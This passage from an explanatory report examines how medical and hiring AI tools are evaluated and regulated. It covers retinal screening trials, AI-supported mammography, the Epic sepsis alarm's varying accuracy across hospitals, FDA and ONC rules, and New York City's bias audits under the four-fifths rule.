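| Sensitivity | 87.2% | 93.0% | 79.6% |
| Lower end of interval | 81.8% | 83.3% | 75.1% |
| Had to be above | 75% | 82% | 75% |
| Specificity | 90.7% | 91.4% | 88.4% |
| Lower end of interval | 88.3% | 88.2% | 86.1% |
| Had to be above | 77.5% | 87% | 77.5% |

The figures for LumineticsGo are per eye and the others are per patient. IDx-DR would have narrowly failed AEYE-DS's rule on sensitivity. LumineticsGo passed its own rule by a tenth of a percentage point, but its measured sensitivity was below both the 85% from 2018 and the 80% that its researchers call the FDA threshold. Letting each maker justify its own target makes some sense, since a cheaper camera may reach more patients. But a doctor who knows only that all three systems met their pass marks can't tell how different those marks were.

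The LumineticsGo trial also shows how much a pass mark depends on the reference standard. The software found 79.6% of diseased eyes when judged against the wide-angle pictures and scans, but 97.3% when judged against experts who graded the same handheld pictures it had read. Those experts, at the Wisconsin reading centre, found only 67.2% of diseased eyes from the handheld pictures, so they would have failed. Much of the disease was outside the area the camera could capture. A rule requiring "95% sensitivity" without naming the reference standard would have let the software pass on the easier comparison.

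### In ordinary clinics

Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, tested the software on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital in 2020 and 2021. The software gave a result for only 555 of them (63.4%). Staff couldn't take a full set of pictures for 92 patients, and the software rejected the pictures of another 228.

The German study's conditions were harsher than the American trial's. To imitate a busy practice, the researchers used no eye drops and did not let staff retake rejected pictures. They also took some pictures with a camera not named on the American label. In the American trial, 64.7% of patients had usable pictures at the first attempt, which is close to the German figure. The patients were different, so the match may be partly luck, but retakes and eye drops probably explain much of the gap between 63% and 96%.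 A clinic that skips retakes and eye drops to save time is therefore not using the test as the FDA assessed it.

Older patients were less likely to get a result. Patients who got one were 46 years old on average, while those whose pictures the software rejected were 61. Only 32% of patients with pupils narrower than 3 mm got a result. Practice helped at least one medical student, whose share of patients with rejected pictures fell from 47% on the first day to zero on the fourth.

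Among patients with a result, IDx-DR detected severe disease with 94.4% sensitivity and 90.5% specificity. It rated the disease as more severe than the examining eye doctor did in 41% of patients, and less severe in about 5%. Some of the higher ratings may be correct, since the reference standard here was a single doctor's examination, and the earlier studies suggest that doctors miss a good deal of disease. Sensitivity and specificity both dropped when the researchers included the patients without a result, which most researchers don't do. A scoping review cited in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment* found nearly 31 studies that left unusable images out of their reported results.

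Google ran into the same difficulty in Thailand with its own software. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics. The software was more than 90% accurate in the laboratory but rejected more than a fifth of the images in the clinics, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients with rejected images had to see a specialist elsewhere on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections added to the wait.

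Deep-learning software can still read usable pictures accurately. A larger Thai study of 7,651 patients, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested a deep-learning system in a national screening programme while specialists checked every image. *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases* reports that the system had a sensitivity of 91.4% and a specificity of 95.4% for sight-threatening disease, comparable to the specialists.

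Software can also reject too few images. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested a different program in 10 Danish general practices. Human checkers judged 18.6% of the images unusable, but the software flagged none, so it would have scored 100% on imageability. It found 14 of 19 diseased eyes (73.7%), with a wide confidence interval of 51% to 88% because there were so few cases. A minimum for imageability therefore needs a second check on whether the images the software accepts are good enough to read.

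A high rate of usable images can be genuine. *Evaluation of the degree of agreement in the diagnosis of diabetic retinopathy* reports that in the Spanish Retisalud programme, both eye doctors and the software judged 99.8% of nearly 2,000 images usable. The staff there used no eye drops either, but they worked with a single camera under identical lighting.

### Comparing with what patients get now

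A pass mark of 85% is the same whether patients currently see an excellent specialist or no one. The alternative is to compare the AI with current practice, preferably on something that matters to patients. Breast screening suits this approach because many countries already have an organised programme to compare with.

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, compared this with a system in which AI scored each examination, sent it to one or two radiologists, and marked suspicious areas for them. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to the AI-supported system and 52,872 to the usual one, according to The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*.

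The researchers' main outcome was *interval cancers*, which are breast cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last one. The researchers had to wait for these diagnoses before they could count them. Readers had missed some of the cancers that were visible on the mammogram, while others grew quickly afterwards.

They chose a *non-inferiority* design, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. This makes sense when the new method has another advantage, in this case less reading for radiologists. The margin was 20%. With usual reading, 1.76 women per 1,000 had an interval cancer, so the limit for AI-supported reading was about 2.11 per 1,000. As in the eye trial, the whole confidence interval had to stay below the limit.

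HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports an interval cancer rate of 1.55 per 1,000 with AI. That is about 82 cancers, against 93 without AI, a ratio of 0.88. A standard calculation from those counts gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the system passed. It is also above 1, so the trial did not establish that AI prevents interval cancers, although there were 12% fewer with it.

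The result was closer than the headline rates suggest, because the system would have failed with a margin of 15%. The trial's margin is as much a judgement as the 80% for eye disease. Using it means accepting the possibility of about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women to save radiologists' time, and a patient might reasonably want a smaller number. If the rates stayed the same, a trial would need roughly 185,000 women for the system to pass with a margin of 10%.

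AI-supported screening also found more cancers. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports a sensitivity of 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups. In women with extremely dense breasts, where tumours are harder to see, sensitivity was 71.1% with AI and 60% without it.

These percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without, a difference of 76, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers with AI. Chance may account for part of the difference. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, so finding them early may help. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had treatment they did not need. Every extra cancer found at screening raises sensitivity, whether or not it would have caused harm. On a pass mark for sensitivity alone, the AI would have scored higher for finding harmless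 tumours, which is a good reason to make interval cancers the main outcome.

### What each approach costs, and whom it misses

The eye trial took seven months to recruit 900 people, and the FDA made its decision nine months later. The Swedish trial needed more than 100,000 women and took nearly five years from the first enrolment to the main result. Few companies could afford a trial that size for every product, and the maker may have replaced the software by the time the trial ends.

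Accuracy is a safer substitute for patient outcomes in eye disease than in breast cancer. In older trials, some patients with retinopathy went without treatment, so researchers know what the severity scale predicts. According to Abràmoff and colleagues' 2024 paper, untreated patients at level 35 or above had an 18.5% chance of developing the most advanced form of the disease within three years, compared with at most 1.8% for those at lower levels. Software that agrees with this scale therefore identifies people at real risk. Repeating such trials would also be hard to justify now that treatment exists. The eye trial still couldn't show that anyone kept their sight, because that depends on whether patients go on to see a specialist.

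A weakness of non-inferiority is that it assumes current practice is good enough. If each new product only has to be "not much worse" than the last, quality can decline without any product failing. Three successive products that were each 10% worse would together raise the interval cancer rate by a third. A fixed pass mark avoids this, provided the regulator doesn't lower it. The Swedish comparison also provides little evidence about countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram, because the AI would be compared with a different standard there.

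The Swedish researchers left only 19 of 105,934 women out of their analysis, while the eye researchers could not include 81 of their 900 patients in the main accuracy figures. A comparison of whole groups can count everybody, including people whose images are hard to read, because it follows what happened to them and doesn't need a result from the software. But the women in the Swedish trial had all come for screening, and neither trial covered people who never turn up.

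For diabetic eye disease, those people may matter more than a few points of sensitivity. In ACCESS, a randomised trial in young people with diabetes, everyone offered an AI examination during their diabetes appointment completed one, compared with 22% of those referred to an eye clinic in the usual way. Of those with abnormal AI results, 64% went on to see a specialist, compared with 22% of the other group.

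Abràmoff and colleagues build this into a measure that they call *population achieved sensitivity*. In simplified form it is:

share of patients found ≈ sensitivity × share of patients screened × share who get a result

Suppose clinics with IDx-DR screen 40% of their patients (an invented figure). IDx-DR has a sensitivity of 87.2% and gives a result for 96.1% of patients, so the clinics find 0.872 × 0.40 × 0.961, or about 34%, of all patients with the disease. LumineticsGo has a sensitivity of 81.5% per patient and gives a result for 95.8%, so clinics using it must screen about 43% to find as many. If its cheaper camera lets them screen half of their patients, they find 39%. But patients who would have been screened either way are more likely to have their disease missed. In its trial, LumineticsGo missed 14 of 60 eyes with sight-threatening disease. The researchers say that none of the 14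 needed immediate treatment, but those patients would have gone home with a negative result.

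## A sepsis alarm: reliability from one hospital to the next

IDx-DR had to pass a trial before doctors could use it, but the Epic Sepsis Model, an alarm built into Epic's hospital record software, reached hundreds of American hospitals before anyone outside the company had tested it thoroughly.

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to an infection that damages the patient's own organs. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports about 1.7 million adult hospital stays for sepsis in the US each year, and cites research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. A warning is therefore most useful before doctors have noticed the sepsis themselves.

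Epic Systems, which sells electronic health record software, released the model in 2018. According to MedCity News (2021), the model calculates a risk score every 15 minutes from vital signs, laboratory values and other information in the patient's record. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert.

### The 2021 test

University of Michigan researchers tested the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Its AUROC was 0.63, which they called "substantially worse" than Epic's own figure, according to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters, so a shortage of data probably doesn't explain the gap.

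With the decision threshold at 6, the alarm flagged 6,971 stays, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, and the alarm missed 1,709 of them (67%). Its precision was about 12%. The alarm found 33% of the sepsis cases, not much better than the roughly 18% it would have found by flagging the same number of stays at random.

In most of the 843 cases the alarm found, doctors had given antibiotics on time anyway. Treatment was late in only 183. Staff would have had to follow up about 38 flagged hospital stays for each patient the alarm might have helped.

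### Why the figures differed

Epic had trained the model to predict sepsis as recorded in billing codes. Hospital staff assign these codes to get paid, and a code can show that a patient had sepsis without showing when it began. The Michigan researchers instead used clinical criteria, such as signs of organ failure, to identify cases and date their onset. One of the researchers, in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, accepts Epic's analysis as correct on its own terms but calls a definition based on billing codes alone "imprecise".

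The two sides also disagreed about what counts as early. MedCity News reports that Epic set the onset of sepsis at the moment the clinician intervened. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. The order goes into the record, the score rises, and the alarm sounds at 12:15. At 14:00 the patient meets the formal criteria. Measured against the criteria, the alarm was an hour and three quarters early, but the doctor had already acted 15 minutes before it. (The times are invented.)

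This could happen because the first version used antibiotics as one of its inputs. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for its poor results in outside tests. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 adults that raised the same concern. The model looks accurate if testers include predictions made after patients have been tested or treated for sepsis, but by then clinicians already suspect it.

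Testers must also decide what to count. They can score each hospital stay once, by whether the alarm sounded before sepsis began, or score each of the predictions made every 15 minutes, by whether sepsis followed within a set period, such as four hours. When Wong and colleagues tested a later version at Michigan, the AUROC was 0.82 when scored by stay and 0.75 when scored by prediction.

Finally, the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more people with several conditions, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports that the AUROC across outside tests of the first version ranged from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. A hospital could not have used any one of these results to predict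 how well the model would work there.

### The second version

Epic released a new version of the alarm in November 2022. It defines sepsis by a standard called Sepsis-3, which requires a suspected infection and new organ damage. Epic can tune the new version on each hospital's past patients. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites.

Wong and colleagues tested the alarm on 227,091 visits to four health systems between 2023 and 2025. All four had tuned the model locally. For a fair comparison, the researchers set the decision threshold at each site so that the alarm found 60% of sepsis cases.

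| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Decision threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Precision | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median lead over doctors (hours) | 7.1 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

The new version had a higher AUROC than the old one at every site. On the same patients, the old version's AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version also performed well when the researchers counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a blood culture or a lactate test (a common check for sepsis). Even so, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the old version in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one.

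The thresholds differ most. Michigan needs a setting of 14 to find 60% of its cases, so it would find far fewer if it copied Emory's setting of 37. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at detecting sepsis that begins before patients arrive than sepsis that begins in hospital, which tends to be more complex. Michigan and Oregon, the two sites with lower AUROCs, are referral centres with many complicated cases. The researchers found no sign that age, sex or race independently made the model much better or worse.

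The 60% figure excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria in the first hour of a visit, because the model is unreliable then if no blood count is available. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan and 10% at Emory. If they count as missed, the alarm found about 42% of cases at Michigan and 54% at Emory. As with the unreadable retinal photographs, the accuracy figure applies only to patients for whom the software could give an answer. The alarm may have had little to add for the excluded patients, though, since people who arrive that ill usually get attention quickly.

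A model can perform well outside the health system that developed it. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested Sepsis Watch, developed at Duke Health, on 205,005 visits to another health system's emergency departments and measured an AUROC of 0.906 to 0.960. But sepsis seems to be easier to predict in emergency departments.

### Rarer disease, calibration and drift

Suppose MetroHealth installed an alarm with the 60% sensitivity and 83% specificity measured at Michigan. The table shows what would happen in 10,000 visits at each hospital's rate of sepsis.

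| | Michigan's rate (4.1%) | MetroHealth's rate (1.8%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 410 | 180 |
| Cases found | 246 | 108 |
| False alarms | 1,630 | 1,669 |
| Precision | 13% | 6% |

Precision falls by more than half, for the same reason the X-ray tool's precision fell when collapsed lungs were rarer. The actual precision at MetroHealth was 20%, because specificity there was 96%. A hospital can't predict its precision from its own rate of sepsis unless it knows that sensitivity and specificity will stay the same, and in this study specificity changed.

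*Calibration* is how well predicted risks match what happens. If a model gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of sepsis, about 100 of them should develop it. If only 40 do, the model overstates the risk. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, so halving every score would make well-calibrated predictions wrong by a factor of two but leave AUROC unchanged. In the 2021 test, the model had poor calibration as well as a low AUROC. Tuning on local data can correct the predicted risks, but rescaling the scores won't improve how a model ranks patients.

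*Drift* is a change in a model's performance over time as patients, equipment or medical practice change. It resembles the distribution shift that robustness tests check for, but it can happen within one hospital after testing ends.

An alarm can also cause drift. Under Sepsis-3, doctors' orders for a blood culture and antibiotics are part of the evidence that a patient has an infection. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both for a patient with failing kidneys, that patient may count as a sepsis case, and the alert as correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. The effect was probably small, because they found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived and all four sites had already used the old alarm. A hospital installing its first alarm would have less reason to assume the effect is small.

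### What a reliability requirement would have to specify

To apply the AI Act's duty of consistent performance to a sepsis alarm, someone would have to decide where and how often to test it, and what level of performance to require.

A rule based on average performance could hide the alarm's poor performance at one site. Suppose the rule allowed at most six flagged visits for each true case. The alarm would pass across the four health systems combined, where the figure was about five, but fail at Michigan, where it was nearly eight. The rule would also have to specify the definition of sepsis, the counting method and how to handle excluded patients, or a hospital could pass by changing one of them.

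Alert burden needs its own limit. Wong and colleagues calculate that, over a 12-hour period, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that followed. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours cuts the total substantially, but the remaining alerts are no more accurate. A hospital with a nurse free to check each alert could tolerate more of them than one where alerts interrupt a doctor.

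How often a hospital should check the alarm depends on how many sepsis cases it has. Michigan had 1,345 in four months, or about 336 a month. If the alarm detects 60% of them, the 95% confidence interval for a month of data is 55% to 65%, so a monthly check could detect a large drop. A small hospital with 10 cases a month would have only 30 in three months, and the interval would be 42% to 75%. About a year of data would narrow it to 51% to 68%. Counting alerts is quicker because it doesn't require waiting for diagnoses. If the daily number doubles, something has changed, but the cause could be the patients rather than the software.

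The rule must then set the levels of sensitivity that trigger action. To use invented figures, a drop from 60% to 50% might require the hospital to retune the alarm, and a drop to 40% might require it to switch the alarm off. Switching it off also carries risks. Wong and colleagues could not test both versions silently because the hospitals depended on the alarm for patient care. A sensible rule would therefore require a backup, such as regular checks by nurses, before a hospital switches the alarm off.

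### Which sepsis software the FDA reviews

US law exempts some decision-support software for doctors from regulation as a medical device. The FDA's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) sets out four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, must work with ordinary medical information, must support a professional's decision, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations.

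Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave a risk score for a condition was a device, as MedTech Dive notes. Under the looser 2026 version, the FDA no longer intends to enforce device rules against some software that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems. But software that predicts heart problems within the next 24 hours remains a device under FDA oversight.

A sepsis alarm also warns of an emergency within hours, so by the same reasoning it should be a device. But the guidance isn't binding, and lawyers see some doubt about urgent decisions in general. According to the National Law Review, the FDA removed most of its earlier language on them but left at least one passage, perhaps by oversight. The condition on signals is also hard to apply. Continuous glucose readings count as a pattern, which makes the software a device, while routine vital signs taken at separate visits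 generally do not. An alarm that recalculates a hospital patient's risk every 15 minutes falls between these cases.

The FDA authorised its first AI sepsis tool, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, on 2 April 2024. Hospitals were already using others that the FDA had not reviewed. According to the FDA's order (2024), the software uses up to 22 inputs to place patients in one of four risk categories for the next 24 hours. It is only for patients who have had a blood culture ordered and whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis. The maker, Prenosis, therefore doesn't have to show that the software detects sepsis before a doctor does. That makes its claim easier to test, but a hospital can't use the tool in place of an alarm that monitors every patient.

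The order also created special controls for later products of the same type. Makers must test on representative patients, justify how they define sepsis, report results by study site, and measure how the output changes when inputs vary or go missing. After release, they must regularly assess performance in real use, look for the causes of any change, and tell users how well the device is performing. These controls cover much of what a reliability requirement needs, but they include no figures. Each maker proposes and justifies its own performance goals, and the controls don't set a monitoring interval, a limit on alerts, or a performance level at which the maker must correct or withdraw the software.

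### Approving updates in advance

A maker that monitors its software will sometimes want to change it, and a significant change to a device normally needs a new FDA review. Since 2022, US law has allowed a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

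A hypothetical plan for a sepsis tool allows yearly retraining on each hospital's records, provided that the new version finds at least 60% of cases in data not used for training and raises no more alerts than the old one. Under such a plan, the maker would have to set the pass mark for an update before seeing the result, much as the ISO/IEC draft on robustness requires for a first test.

These plans cover only changes that the maker intends, whereas drift comes from changes in the hospital that may go unnoticed. A plan can speed up a repair, but someone still has to discover that the software needs repairing. The special controls for sepsis software require a monitoring plan but don't mention a change control plan.

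### A disclosure rule about to end

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, certifies health record software. Since January 2025, it has required certified products that offer a predictive tool to make 31 facts about the tool available to users. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) lists examples, including who paid for the tool, the data behind it, its known limits, and how the developer tested it and will monitor it. ONC's guide for developers, *Decision support interventions*, confirms that the duty covers tools a record company supplies as part of its certified product, even if another company developed them. The record company must also analyse and manage the risks of these tools.

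In October 2026, ONC repealed both duties in a rule called HTI-5. They remain in force until the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). ONC had proposed removing 34 of its 60 certification criteria and ultimately removed 14, but it still dropped the AI disclosures. Developers will also no longer face federal certification audits of how they monitor drift, as Pennic (2026) explains in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*.

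ONC gave three reasons for the repeal: clinicians rarely opened the disclosures while treating patients, compliance costs discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and federal rules against discrimination. Most public comments on this part opposed the repeal. Some said the main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose, buy and check software, not doctors at the bedside.

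The objection is persuasive, because a buyer who learned that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes would have had good reason to run a local test before switching the alarm on. The argument that the FDA is responsible for safety is also weak for tools that the FDA doesn't review. But a disclosure describes tests done elsewhere, so Michigan couldn't have learned from one that the alarm's AUROC there would be 0.63.

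### Who should test locally

One argument for having hospitals test the model is that only the hospital has its patients' records, and only its staff can say how many false alarms they can handle. Wong and colleagues recommend that every hospital using the model validate it internally. Drummond Group's *Unveiling Progress*, a commentary on the original disclosure rule, argues that managing the risks of some predictive tools would be difficult for a health-record company and should fall to the healthcare provider or its development partner. A hospital also has less reason than the seller to choose a definition of sepsis that makes the model look better.

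However, Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly install sepsis tools without validating them. A small hospital may have no statistician, and with 10 cases a month it would learn little from its own figures for most of a year. The developer can compare hundreds of hospitals, notice a problem that several of them might otherwise each discover separately, and change the model, which a hospital usually can't do with proprietary software.

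Responding to a review that called for local validation, Epic told TechTarget that most of the reviewed studies concerned older models, and that its current sepsis model has built-in tools for adapting to each site. The four-hospital study partly supports this, since the tuned version did better at all four hospitals. But every hospital had tuned the model, so the study can't show how much the tuning helped. Precision also still ranged from 13% to 26%, so a hospital that tunes the model still needs to test it locally.

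The most workable division is for the developer to provide the test method and the software to run it and to fix faults, while the hospital supplies the data, sets the limit on alerts and decides when to switch the alarm off. Small hospitals could pool their results with similar ones, but this could hide a problem that only one of them has. The FDA's special controls already require the developer to do the monitoring, but it still needs hospitals' data. For tools that the FDA doesn't review, the purchase contract will determine who does what once the disclosure rule ends. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 disclosures into that contract and ask for them again with every update. A large hospital group may be able to insist on this, but a small hospital, which has the most trouble doing its own testing, will probably have less bargaining power.

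## The four-fifths rule and New York City's bias audits

Unlike a hospital with a sepsis alarm, an employer rarely learns which applicants its tool wrongly rejected. American regulators have therefore long counted how many people from each group are selected, which they can observe. They have judged these numbers by the four-fifths rule since 1978, and New York City uses the same calculation in its audits of AI hiring tools.

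### Where the rule comes from

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), a company required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither had much to do with job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. The Supreme Court ruled that such requirements can violate Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even if the employer does not intend to discriminate. Lawyers call this kind of discrimination *disparate impact*.

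*Griggs* didn't say how large a difference between groups has to be. California supplied a figure in October 1972, when a state panel of 32 professionals published guidelines with an 80% test. Four federal agencies adopted the figure in the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978). (The EEOC, or Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, enforces federal law against job discrimination.) The formula is one division:

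impact ratio = a group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most-selected group

The agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8, but not a higher one, as evidence of *adverse impact*, their term for a substantially worse outcome for one group. The EEOC's *Adoption of Questions and Answers to Clarify and Provide a Common Interpretation* (1979) explains that this is a rule of thumb, not a legal definition, and was meant to keep the agencies' attention on serious discrepancies.

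The Guidelines apply the rule to race, sex and ethnic group. They exclude age and disability, which come under other laws.

### When the ratio and the statistics disagree

Suppose an employer selects 500 of 1,000 men and 420 of 1,000 women. (This case and the other worked cases below are invented.) The rates are 50% and 42%, so the ratio is 0.84 and the employer passes. To see whether chance could explain the gap, a statistician divides it by its standard error, which is the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. Overall, 46% of applicants were selected, so:

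standard error = √(0.46 × 0.54 × (1/1,000 + 1/1,000)) ≈ 0.022

z = (0.50 − 0.42) ÷ 0.022 ≈ 3.6

If the process treated men and women alike, a gap this large would turn up only about once in 3,000 times.

A small firm selects 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women. Its ratio is 0.6, so it fails the four-fifths rule, but z is only about 0.9, which means chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in three. An exact calculation, which is better suited to such small numbers, puts the probability closer to two in three. If the firm had selected one more woman, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8, which passes.

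The agencies anticipated both problems. Under the EEOC's Guidelines, a gap that passes the rule may still count as adverse impact if it is significant "in both statistical and practical terms", and a gap that fails may not count if it is based on small numbers. For the small firm, the agencies can look at results over a longer period, or at what happened when other employers used the same procedure. For the large employer, they would have to decide whether the gap matters in practice. If women had passed at the men's rate, 80 more of them would have got through, and most people would probably say that matters.

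Replacing the rule with a significance test would create a different problem, because very small differences can be statistically significant in large samples. If a widely used tool selected 50.0% of a million men and 49.8% of a million women, the difference would be significant (z ≈ 2.8), although the ratio of their selection rates would be 0.996. Cascio and Aguinis (2001), in *The Federal Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, listed the rule and its relation to significance testing among the matters to reconsider if the agencies revised the Guidelines, which they never did.

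### The same tool can pass or fail

The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Suppose a tool's scores follow a bell curve for both sexes, and women's average is a fifth of a standard deviation lower than men's. The table shows how the ratio changes as the employer raises the decision threshold.

| Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 86% | 0.96 |
| 50% | 42% | 0.84 |
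| 10% | 6.9% | 0.69 |
| 1% | 0.58% | 0.58 |

Every row uses the same tool and the same applicants. An employer who fails the four-fifths rule at 10% could pass it by inviting half the men and 42% of the women to a first interview and making the real selection then. A vendor can't truthfully say that its tool "has an impact ratio of 0.84" without also saying where the customer sets the threshold.

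Moving the selection to a later stage doesn't necessarily avoid the rule, because the agencies look first at the result of the whole hiring process, which the Guidelines call the "bottom line". Suppose a screening tool passes 500 of 1,000 men and 350 of 1,000 women, a ratio of 0.70. Recruiters then hire 100 of those men and 91 of those women. The overall ratio is 0.91, so in usual circumstances the agencies would take no action over the tool. But in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a balanced final result does not protect an employer from a lawsuit by people whom one step of the process shut out.

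### What an employer can answer

Under the Guidelines, a procedure with an adverse impact counts as discrimination unless the employer has *validated* it, which means gathering evidence that it relates to the job. For the call-centre tool, that could be data showing that people with higher scores do the job better. The employer should also look for alternatives and, if two procedures are about equally valid, use the one with less adverse impact. Evidence that justifies using a procedure to pass or fail applicants may not justify using it to rank them, as many AI tools do.

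Congress wrote a similar sequence into Title VII in 1991. An applicant must first show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". If the employer shows this, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

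An employer whose numbers show no adverse impact doesn't have to validate its selection methods, though the Guidelines encourage it to. An employer may therefore use a tool that picks people almost at random and never test whether it works.

### What New York City requires

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law to require employers to commission bias audits of AI hiring tools. The city council passed it in 2021, and enforcement began on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses such a tool for hiring or promotion in the city must have had it independently audited within the past year, publish a summary of the results, and notify candidates at least ten business days before using it. Fines are $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

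The law applies to tools built on machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI that produce a score, classification or recommendation, if the output "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. The city's 2023 rules define that word narrowly, so a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to override other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that lets the call-centre tool reject CVs that nobody has read is covered. If recruiters read every CV and give the score no more weight than their own opinion, the employer can conclude that it isn't covered. Employers make this judgement themselves, and outsiders can't see how much weight recruiters give the score.

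For a tool that selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The combined figures can reveal something that the separate ones hide:

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 180 | 45% | 0.90 |
| Black men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 100 | 30 | 30% | 0.60 |

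The ratio by sex is 0.84 (42% of women against 50% of men), and the ratio by race is also 0.84 (40% against 47.5%). These two ratios do not show that the tool selects Black women at 60% of the rate for men.

Many tools score candidates and leave the selection to the employer. For these tools, the auditor calculates what the rules call each group's *scoring rate*, the share of the group that scored above the median for the whole sample. The impact ratio is a group's scoring rate divided by the highest scoring rate of any group. This is equivalent to assuming that every employer selects the top half. For the bell-curve tool in the earlier example, with equal numbers of men and women, about 54% of men and 46% of women would score above the median, giving a ratio of 0.85. An employer that interviews only one man in ten has a real ratio of 0.69, but its published audit can truthfully report 0.85.

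The public summary must give the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, the selection or scoring rates, the impact ratios, and how many people the auditor couldn't assign to a category. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2% of the data if they explain why and still publish its rate. This avoids conclusions based on very few people, but some small groups may never get a ratio.

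The rules leave much to the auditor. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that they don't settle how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An audit can also exclude some historical data, such as a particular period, as long as the summary discloses this. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) draw on audits they collected while building software to automate the work for their auditing firm. They list the reliability of the data, the choice of demographic groups and the impact ratio itself among the points other cities should reconsider before copying the law.

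The law requires employers to publish their ratios, whether 0.5 or 0.95, but sets no minimum. The idea is that applicants, journalists and lawyers will act on what they read. Discrimination is still illegal under other laws, and a published ratio of 0.5 would help anyone who wanted to sue. An employer with low ratios therefore has a strong reason to decide that its tool falls outside this law's definition.

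### Who published an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had student investigators look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as a job applicant might. The students found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. Nearly all the audits reported impact ratios above 0.8.

Both findings are hard to interpret. An employer without an audit might be breaking the law, might not use AI in hiring, or might have decided that the law doesn't apply because its recruiters have enough influence over decisions. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because a missing audit can't prove a violation. The high ratios could mean that the tools treat groups fairly evenly, or that employers with worse results didn't publish them.

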